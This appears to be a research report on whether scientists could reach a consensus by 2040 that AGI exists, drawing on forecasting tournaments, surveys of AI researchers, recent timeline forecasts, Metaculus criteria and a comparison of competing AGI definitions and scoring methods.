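The Bostrom question has its first deadline in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute found that AI had progressed faster on benchmarks than the forecasters expected, and the superforecasters' 1% forecast for 2030 now looks too low. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 short-run questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

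### What could get in the way

In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panelists what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary of the wave doesn't include their answers. The XPT teams discussed the same subject in 2022. According to Hadshar, those who expected AGI late thought that larger models might stop improving, training data might run out, or the last part of the problem might be the hardest. They also mentioned wars, recessions and deliberate slowdowns. Those who expected it early pointed to recent progress and the chance that an arms race would speed up development.

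The LEAP experts had a similar argument in 2025 about whether AI could help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. Sceptics told the Forecasting Research Institute that this would take entirely new kinds of AI, because current models lacked the creativity. Optimists thought better language models would be enough, especially working with human mathematicians and proof-checking software. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence for the optimists' view.

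Nearly all of these obstacles concern the arrival of AGI, but another question from the 2025 wave is closer to whether experts would recognize it. The institute listed several possible weaknesses of AI and asked what share of the expert panel would agree, at the end of 2030, that each was a serious cognitive limitation of the best systems. If most experts still saw serious limitations in the late 2030s, it is hard to imagine most of them agreeing that AGI had arrived, let alone reaching a consensus.

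### Prediction markets

There appears to be no prediction market on whether experts will agree that AGI exists, although one could keep such a forecast up to date, since traders can respond to news within minutes. The nearest equivalent is Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a small market based on a LEAP question. It will be settled using a Federal Reserve study or a similar one. Experts appointed by the Forecasting Research Institute may choose the study, but they have no other role. Other markets and forecasting sites have questions about AGI, but those depend on whether a system passes particular tests.

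*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that needs no outcome. Traders give their probabilities one at a time, and the market has a fixed chance of closing after each one. Most traders then earn money based on how close their probability was to the last trader's. The last trader has seen everyone else's forecasts and so should know the most, which gives the earlier traders a reason to be honest.

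The proof that traders profit from being honest relies on strong assumptions. Traders must start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly, and each hold a separate piece of evidence about a question with a true answer. Experts on AGI mostly see the same published results and disagree about what the term means, so this kind of market could measure which definition is most popular among its traders.

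A market on a panel's vote could have a simpler design, because anyone could see how the vote went. But the panel would still have to exist in 2040, and the Forecasting Research Institute has planned LEAP's surveys only through 2028.

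## Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive indicate how long scientists would have to agree by 2040 that it exists, but not whether they will agree. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, which would leave no time before 2040. Several forecasters who revised their dates in the autumn of 2026 expect something like AGI, or well beyond it, between 2027 and 2030, which would leave about ten years or more. The newer dates deserve more weight because AI has improved much faster than most researchers expected, though some are for milestones that a scientist could agree had been reached without calling the result AGI.

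### What AI researchers expected in 2023

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers had all recently published in one of six leading AI venues. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that science would continue without serious disruption.

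The combined answers of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved only one year earlier over six years, then thirteen years earlier in a little over one year. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys, and researchers seem to react strongly to recent developments.

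The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents a set of probabilities and asked for the matching years. They gave the other half a set of years and asked for the probabilities. People who supplied years gave HLMI even odds of arriving by 2040, the deadline in this report's question, while people who supplied probabilities gave it even odds by 2057.

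### Two answers 69 years apart

In another part of the survey, 774 people forecast when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave this a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after the 50% date for HLMI.

The two answers are very hard to reconcile. Every job, whether a surgeon's or a shop assistant's, consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, so full automation should be possible as soon as HLMI is, or shortly afterwards.

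For both milestones, respondents read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* is therefore mistaken in saying that the question about jobs required economic deployment, which would have explained some of the gap between the two dates. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point out that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted. They also note that, before answering about full automation, respondents had to give dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job probably leads people to give a later date for automating everything. The gap isn't a fluke, because it exceeded sixty years in the 2016, 2022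 and 2023 surveys.

This makes the survey a poor source for estimating the chance that AGI will arrive, which a forecast of consensus needs. A straight line between the published points gives about a 36% chance of HLMI by 2040, but only about 12% for full automation. Both milestones also concern feasibility, and scientists are unlikely to agree that AGI has been achieved if nobody has built it.

The gap also suggests a problem for any future poll on whether AGI exists. Researchers who think about tasks in the abstract might say yes, while similar researchers who have just pictured a nurse or an electrician might say no. The order of the questions could therefore partly determine whether a poll finds a consensus.

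### Doubts about scaling

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a study by 24 experienced researchers, along with a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. More than 60% thought any system approaching human reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning it would use explicit rules and logic as well as learned patterns.

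Current approaches have improved a lot since then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four sources of progress: training on more data with more computing power, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), giving models more time to think, and building software that lets them work as agents. In March 2025 Todd had predicted that all four would keep working through 2028, and as of October 2026 they still were. The 76% could still be right, because scaling could stop short of AGI. Some of the 76% may also think that a model surrounded by tools and other software is no longer the kind of system they doubted.

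The AAAI result may be more useful as evidence about the recognition lag than about when AGI will arrive, because it doesn't forecast a date. Someone who doubts scaling can still expect a new method to produce AGI by 2030. But if a company builds a very capable system by scaling, three-quarters of these researchers will have to choose between admitting they were wrong and denying that the system is AGI. Some will admit it, but denial will be easy as long as AGI has no agreed definition.

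Researchers have become more worried. In the AAAI survey, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The questions differ, so the comparison is loose. Researchers can also think a system is dangerous without thinking it is generally intelligent, so their worry does not amount to recognising AGI.

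### The forecasts of autumn 2026

The most detailed new forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave dates for two milestones:

- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* exists roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. All the authors think this will probably happen in 2027.
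- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The authors put the chance of this before 2028 at 35–65%, and also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work.

It would be hard to deny that Top-Expert-Dominating AI was AGI, except by objecting that it had no body or wasn't conscious. It would be much easier to deny that a Superhuman AI Researcher was AGI, because it could be brilliant at AI research but mediocre at law or teaching. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects this difference to matter only briefly, since an AI that can take over AI research can build a broader successor.

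Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Most of their simple projections of the trend put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and a version of their full model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027.

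These methods are less independent than they look, because much of the evidence concerns one company. The group's dates have also moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows that the median date of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, slipped from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. By April, faster progress in coding had persuaded Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) to bring their dates forward again, as they explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made hardly any change in August, but the dates could move later again, given how much they shifted in the three months to April.

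Others have shifted their forecasts in the same direction, usually by less. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Superhuman AI is a higher bar than AGI under most definitions, so Sentinel presumably expects AGI by then.

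The investor Nathan Benaich predicted simply "AGI 2027" in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review of the field. It was the last of the report's nine predictions for the following twelve months. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether the prediction can be graded, objects that it doesn't define AGI. Benaich grades the report's predictions each year, and counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But without a definition, he could count "AGI 2027" as right even if most scientists disagreed.

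### How Metaculus fixes its criteria

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids that problem by listing tests in advance. It has two long-running questions about when someone will devise, test and publicly announce a general AI system. One concerns a "weakly general" system and the other a fully general one. According to the Longterm Wiki, a website that collects material on AI forecasts, the fully general system must meet four requirements at once:

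- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation;
- show certain robotic abilities;
- score highly on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects;
- score highly on APPS, a set of programming problems.

In late July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a median of 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the fully general one. Both figures predate the METR report. The Longterm Wiki had recorded a median of April 2033 for the fully general system in February, so the forecast moved more than two years earlier in about five months. The median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027 in September 2025, slipped to June 2028 by June 2026, and returned to 2027 in July.

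The question about a fully general system could resolve "yes" while most experts still denied that AGI existed. Suppose that in 2031 a company announces a system that meets all four requirements but can't learn anything permanently after its training ends. The Metaculus question would resolve "yes". However, the AAAI panel named the inability to learn continuously as a fundamental shortcoming of current AI, along with poor long-term planning and the lack of a human-like memory for events. Researchers who took that view would say the system was not AGI. The Longterm Wiki also warns that a system could meet every requirement and still be unable to replace human workers.

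Some traders also doubt that a system meeting the Metaculus criteria would be AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a small play-money market on whether the market's creator will feel comfortable using the term AGI for the system that meets them. Its price implied a 76% chance that the creator won't. This is weak evidence because it reflects a few people's guesses about one person's opinion, but the doubt is reasonable. The criteria could also be too strict, since a system that outdid every scientist and lawyer would fail them if it had no robotic ability.

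Another market, Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, would resolve YES only if a system met the Metaculus criteria and industry experts agreed that it had. One trader refused to bet on those terms, saying that industry experts are biased. It is difficult for a forecaster to get the full benefit of both criteria that anyone can check and criteria that depend on what experts think.

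### How good the forecasters have been

Nobody can yet check a forecast of when AGI will arrive, so the evidence comes from smaller predictions, and most of the recent ones were too cautious. Todd describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the estimate. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November.

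As a LEAP panelist, Todd forecast faster AI progress than most but still underestimated it. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Forecasters made the same mistake about time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists what the best AI's time horizon would be at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April, when the survey began.

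Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, however, found that forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were mostly accurate, with one large underestimate, on a cybersecurity test. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that forecasters expected a score of 88% on another benchmark by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. The large errors are mostly in forecasts for 2026, particularly those about mathematics.

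Famous predictions about AI have often been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that grades the most prominent public claims about AI, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as missed. These included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Todd judges company leaders less harshly, finding that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen. These findings are compatible, since a prediction that comes true a year late is a miss by the site's standard and nearly right by Todd's. A year's delay matters little for a question with a 2040 deadline.

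This record is a good reason to prefer dates well before 2047, but it doesn't show how much earlier, and it is much stronger evidence about test performance than about work. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. An economist who looks for AGI in the labour market would therefore have had much less reason to change their mind than a mathematician.

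### When the recognition lag decides the answer

Suppose that AGI arrives in either 2028 or 2037, and that scientists take either 3 or 10 years to agree that it has. Consensus then comes in these years:

| Arrival | Lag of 3 years | Lag of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2031 | 2038 |
| 2037 | 2040 | 2047 |

If scientists take 3 years to agree that AGI has arrived, it must arrive by 2037 for them to agree by the end of 2040. If they take 10 years, it must arrive by 2030. The choice of lag therefore changes the answer only if AGI arrives from 2031 to 2037. For example, if it arrives in 2028, scientists agree in time with either lag, but if it arrives in 2037, a 10-year lag delays agreement until 2047.

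How much the lag matters therefore depends on which forecast is right. The straight line through the 2023 survey's figures for HLMI gives about a 30% chance of arrival by 2037 and 16% by 2030, so a 10-year lag would make a consensus by 2040 roughly half as likely as a 3-year lag would. On the Metaculus date of November 2030, a 10-year lag would bring agreement in November 2040, a month before the deadline. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the same lag would leave about three years.

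The lag between AGI's arrival and its acceptance by scientists also depends on which milestone counts as arrival. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2028 might take 10 years to be generally accepted as AGI, partly because critics would wait for it to succeed in other fields. If a system that beat top experts at virtually everything followed in 2035, scientists might accept it within 3 years. In both cases, acceptance would come by 2038. Adding the 3-year lag to the 2028 arrival would wrongly give 2031, because that lag applies only to the later milestone.

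If there were a deliberate slowdown, whether scientists agree by 2040 could again depend on the lag. Lifland and colleagues assume there won't be a substantial slowdown, but more than half of the researchers in the survey Sandle reports want AI companies to slow down or stop. If a pause delayed arrival from 2028 to 2033, scientists would agree by 2036 with a lag of 3 years, but not until 2043 with a lag of 10.

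All of these cases assume that scientists eventually agree. If they never settle what AGI means, there will be no consensus by 2040, whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2039.

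## What the competing definitions measure

The main definitions of AGI differ in what they measure as well as in the thresholds they set. Two scientists can agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because one counts the tasks it does as well as people and the other looks at how quickly it learns a new one.

### Performance and breadth

Google DeepMind's definition is a scale rather than a single threshold. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine earlier definitions and rates AI systems on two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level. A general system handles a "wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks like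 learning new skills". Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, such as knowing when to ask for help.

| Level | Performance required on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging AGI | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent AGI | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert AGI | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional AGI | At least the 99th percentile |
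| Superintelligence | Better than every human |

Above the lowest level, the comparison group depends on the task. For writing in English, it is adults who are literate and fluent in English.

In September 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at the Emerging level. They thought Competent AGI best matched most existing definitions, but some definitions differed greatly from it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that 2023's language models were already AGI, so their definition corresponds to the Emerging level. OpenAI's definition corresponds to the Exceptional level, three steps higher.

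The scale's biggest weakness is that it has no test. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and how many a system must pass. They expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%. They also write that a system passing the majority of the tasks could count as general for practical purposes. A system that passed 70% might therefore meet the second standard but not the first. They also want testers to keep adding tasks, which would make it harder for companies to train for the test, but a critic could always add another that the system fails.

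Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes five levels of generality for AI agents, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that DeepMind grades performance finely but calls every system either "narrow" or "general".

DeepMind returned to the problem of testing in March 2026, when *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divided cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Evaluators would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, and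 calculate what percentage of the sample the system beat on each faculty.

The result is a profile across ten faculties, and Burnell and colleagues don't say which profile would count as AGI. They think a system that lagged behind people in even one faculty would clearly lack the generality of human intelligence. If a system reached the 99th percentile in all ten, they would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. Many of the tests didn't exist yet. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

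### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as any AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, so people who disagree about current systems can agree on a definition.

Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition of AGI on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Many major intelligence tests follow the theory. They adapted ten broad abilities from it, gave each a maximum of 10 points, and scored two OpenAI models.

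| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

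Storage means learning something new and keeping it, such as the plot of a film a user showed the system last weekend. Retrieval means recalling existing knowledge quickly and without making things up.

A total score of 100% counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that this score represents someone who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults would presumably fall short, so the scoring rule is stricter than the wording of the definition.

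A more basic objection is that tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Aguilera Briones points out that a long record of testing people doesn't settle this. People who do well on one ability tend to do well on the others, so a good result in mathematics is some evidence of a decent memory. That inference fails for AI, since GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories.

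There appear to be no newer official scores. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although much stronger models had come out since. Anyone can score a model by following the task descriptions, but two graders could reach different totals. Some of the missing points are also harder to earn than others. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts the advances that might be needed to earn them into three sizes, from routine engineering to a change as large as the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

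### How a high average can hide a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total could mislead. A system could score 90% overall with nothing for memory storage, and would then suffer from a kind of amnesia. Suppose System A scores 100% on nine abilities and 1% on memory storage, while System B scores 90% on all ten. The ordinary average can hardly tell them apart:

(9 × 100 + 1) / 10 = 90.1

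System B's average is 90. Yet System A might master a company's accounts on Monday and have to relearn them on Tuesday, while System B would have no serious gap in its abilities.

Other kinds of average penalise uneven scores. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, so one very low score dominates the result.

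| Kind of average | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 90% |
| Geometric | 63% | 90% |
| Harmonic | 9% | 90% |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes averaging over the range of means from the harmonic to the arithmetic. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The 58% is an earlier published total, one point above the figure in the table.

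The size of such a penalty is partly arbitrary. The geometric and harmonic means are useless when a score is zero, so Fourati's formula replaces zeros with one-millionth of a percentage point, a number that doesn't represent any measured ability. If System A's memory score were zero, its geometric mean would be 16% with this replacement and 4% if the replacement were a million times smaller.

The choice of average affects a system's measured progress, but not whether it reaches 100%, because every kind of average is 100% only if all ten abilities score 100%. The choice would matter a great deal if people began to call a system AGI at 90% or 95%, which seems likely given how strict the official threshold is.

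### Efficiency in learning new skills

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system learns to do things it was not prepared for. He thinks counting what a system can do is the wrong approach because, as *Pathways to AGI* explains, developers can achieve good performance on a task with enough training data, and this reveals little about how the system would handle something new.

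Two systems might each solve 80% of an unfamiliar family of puzzles, one after learning from three examples and the other after three million. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent.

Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation or brute force. It compares a system with an ordinary person seeing a puzzle for the first time, so human-level efficiency would be the natural threshold for AGI.

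Critics say the test might only measure talent for one kind of abstract puzzle. Its defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and that people find them easy, so a system that fails them has a real gap in ability. Aguilera Briones finds that reply reasonable, but passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a system that solves every puzzle may still learn slowly in a hospital or a law firm. Efficiency is also difficult to calculate for a commercial model, because outsiders rarely know how much similar material it was trained on.

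### Economic output

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition measures performance on paid work and sets the threshold at "most" of it. High-level machine intelligence, the milestone in the surveys of AI researchers, is similar but requires machines to outperform humans at every task and at a lower cost.

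An economic definition measures something many people care about, regardless of how the system works inside. Morris and colleagues object that some intelligent activities have no clear market value, and that legal or ethical reasons might prevent a capable system from ever realising its economic value. Conversely, Hendrycks and colleagues note that a narrow product like the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

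"Most" is also hard to apply. Suppose physical work makes up 40% of the value of all work. A system without a body would have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of the remaining 60% to reach a majority. What counts as valuable work can also change. If AI made bookkeeping almost free, bookkeeping would make up less of the economy, and people would move into work that AI still did badly. AI could keep taking over jobs without ever outperforming people at most of the work that was still valuable. Some forecasters avoid this problem by using a fixed list of jobs from a particular year.

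According to *Pathways to AGI*, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann has a version that is easier to test. An AI agent passes the "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer hires it after seeing its work, without knowing it is an AI. Mann, who prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI, would apply it once AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

### Adapting with limited resources

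Pei Wang, a longtime AGI researcher, defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Because the definition requires those limits, a calculator shows no intelligence in this sense. It is better than anyone at arithmetic, but it never has to handle a problem it wasn't built for.

Wang's definition contrasts most clearly with an earlier one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which Todd quotes in *Do we already have AGI?* as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their definition leaves out how much computing power the agent uses. Under Wang's, a system that succeeded only by trying every possibility on a vast computer would not be showing intelligence.

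Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, also bases his definition on adaptation and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". That suggests a higher standard than coping with change, since a scientist has to decide what is worth investigating and learn from a limited number of experiments.

Adaptation has no obvious threshold that would make it usable as a definition of AGI. A rat adapts to a new environment with little knowledge and a small brain, but few people would call a machine with a rat's abilities AGI. Bennett's version comes closer to setting a threshold, but scientists vary widely in ability, and current AI systems already produce new results in mathematics. Someone would still have to decide how independent the system must be and how good its discoveries are.

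### Refusing to set a threshold

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for the right definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that AGI is too contested to be a good goal, and that researchers should choose more specific ones. The accounts of intelligence they list include Attard-Frost's, which describes it as "value-dependent cognitive performance". On that account, what counts as intelligent depends partly on who is measuring and what they value. If so, people who disagree about AGI may want different things from AI, and experiments can't settle which of those things they should want.

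Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AGI is not a milestone. They expect the economic effects of AI to depend on how quickly people and companies adopt it, and adoption could take decades. A system could therefore cross some threshold of ability without anything dramatic happening that year.

A vague term can still refer to something important. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that governments and companies need to know how fast AI is improving and how much work it could automate, whatever people call the result. Todd proposes replacing AGI with narrower milestones, such as AI that can automate AI research. That would help forecasters, but people would still ask whether AGI had arrived.

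### The choices hidden in a definition

Phrases such as "most cognitive tasks" leave a tester with many decisions to make, and each of them can change the verdict.

| Definition | What it measures | Threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Performance on many tasks | Competent level, on the usual reading | Adults with the relevant skill |
| Psychometric profile | Ten mental abilities | 100% | A well-educated adult |
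| Learning efficiency | Speed of learning new skills | No fixed score | An ordinary person |
| OpenAI's charter | Paid work | Most of it | "Humans" |
| Adaptation | Coping with limited knowledge and resources | None | Nobody in particular |

The choice of comparison group can matter more than the percentile. Suppose 2% of adults can program. A system as good as the median programmer beats the 98% who can't program and half of the 2% who can, which puts it at the 99th percentile of all adults. On DeepMind's 2023 scale, which compares it only with programmers, the same system is at the 50th percentile. Todd prefers the comparison with skilled people because employers hire specialists for most jobs.

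*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. Few people will care if the missing tasks are judging wine and writing limericks, but a system that can't learn from its mistakes may be unable to hold down a job.

Even definitions from the same company differ in how they treat physical ability. Under DeepMind's 2023 scale, physical ability adds to generality but isn't necessary for AGI. DeepMind's 2026 list of abilities includes control of a body or robot as part of generation. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement because they want to measure the mind rather than the machinery attached to it. Marcus, one of those colleagues, had earlier proposed five tests for AGI, including working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

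Most of the definitions don't mention cost. Under the psychometric definition, a system that needed $10,000 of computing power to write a good letter would lose no points for the expense, though it might lose some for being slow. The definition used by the LEAP forecasting panel does set a limit, at five times the cost of human labour.

Few definitions specify reliability either, although Marcus's requires it to be comparable to a person's. Small error rates compound over a long task. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, it completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). An employer would find it useless for that task despite its nearly perfect performance on single steps, unless it could catch its own mistakes.

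The last choice is whether to test a model alone or with its software and tools. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, partly because outsiders often can't separate the parts. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer tests its memory. At a minimum, they want the people in the comparison group to have the same tools.

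Hendrycks and colleagues are much more suspicious of tools. They describe search engines and very long inputs as "capability contortions", which use a strength to make up for a missing ability. For example, an assistant that can't form lasting memories might keep excellent notes and reread them every morning. An evaluator who tests the whole system might pass it on memory, while one who follows Hendrycks and colleagues might say that the notes only hide the missing ability. Todd takes the practical view that if a model would need new software around it to be AGI, there is no AGI until someone builds that software.

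### One claim under six definitions

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones published DAF-AGI, a framework for comparing definitions of AGI, and used it to examine the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on performance.

| Type of definition | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance | AGI, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
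| Economic output | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace most labour |
| Levels of AGI | Emerging, below the Competent level |
| Psychometric profile | Not AGI, because of gaps such as memory storage |
| Learning efficiency | Not AGI, because of low scores on new puzzles |
| No threshold | No verdict |

The claim that a system beats a "well-educated adult" on "many" tasks sounds stronger than it is, because the phrase "well-educated adult" comes from a more demanding standard. Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to match that adult across all ten abilities, while the person making this claim can choose the tasks after seeing the results.

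People who accept the claim could reply that the stricter definitions require the wrong things. They might argue that a system that can do most of what an educated adult gets paid for shouldn't also need a human kind of memory. Aguilera Briones thinks this argument is legitimate, but that it concerns which definition to adopt rather than what the system can do.

DAF-AGI also rates the definitions themselves as low, partial or high on five criteria:

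- whether people could agree on the outcome of a test;
- whether the definition requires breadth;
- whether it says if a system must act on its own;
- whether it names a clear standard of comparison;
- whether results stay comparable over time.

No definition rated high on all five criteria. The psychometric and learning-efficiency definitions did best, each with three high ratings and two partial ones. The performance definition did worst, with one partial rating and four low ones. A separate audit records who wrote each definition, who gains from a particular verdict and who can change the rules.

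These ratings are one person's judgement. Aguilera Briones chose, grouped and scored the definitions and wrote the claim, and acknowledges that independent raters have yet to try the framework. Wang's definition has no category of its own. The performance definition is a composite of popular views that no particular researcher proposed. Because this loose definition and the claim are both based on doing well at tasks, the definition was almost bound to support the claim. It is more informative that none of the other definitions did.

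The verdicts used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so they don't apply to the AI of late 2026. The learning-efficiency verdict might now be different. It relied on a contest in which the best entry scored 24% on the second version of Chollet's test, according to ARC Prize. By September 2026, ARC Prize listed scores of at least 95% for GPT-6, though the contest entry cost only 20 cents per puzzle and the two results may not be directly comparable. The psychometric verdict is harder to update because the latest official score is still GPT-5's.

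## Whether disagreement over the definition rules out a consensus

Disagreement over what AGI means makes a scientific consensus harder to reach but not impossible, because scientists with different definitions can still agree about a system that meets all of them. A more serious obstacle to a consensus by 2040 is that such a system may arrive too late, or that scientists may lose interest in the term before it does.

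The pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. The same system can be AGI under one accepted definition and not under another.
2. The definitions differ because people disagree about which abilities are worth counting, and not only about facts.
3. More evidence about what AI can do won't settle a disagreement about what is worth counting.
4. Scientists can't reach a consensus that AGI exists without a shared criterion for it.

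If all four are true, progress in AI won't produce a consensus by itself. Someone would also have to persuade scientists to adopt the same definition.

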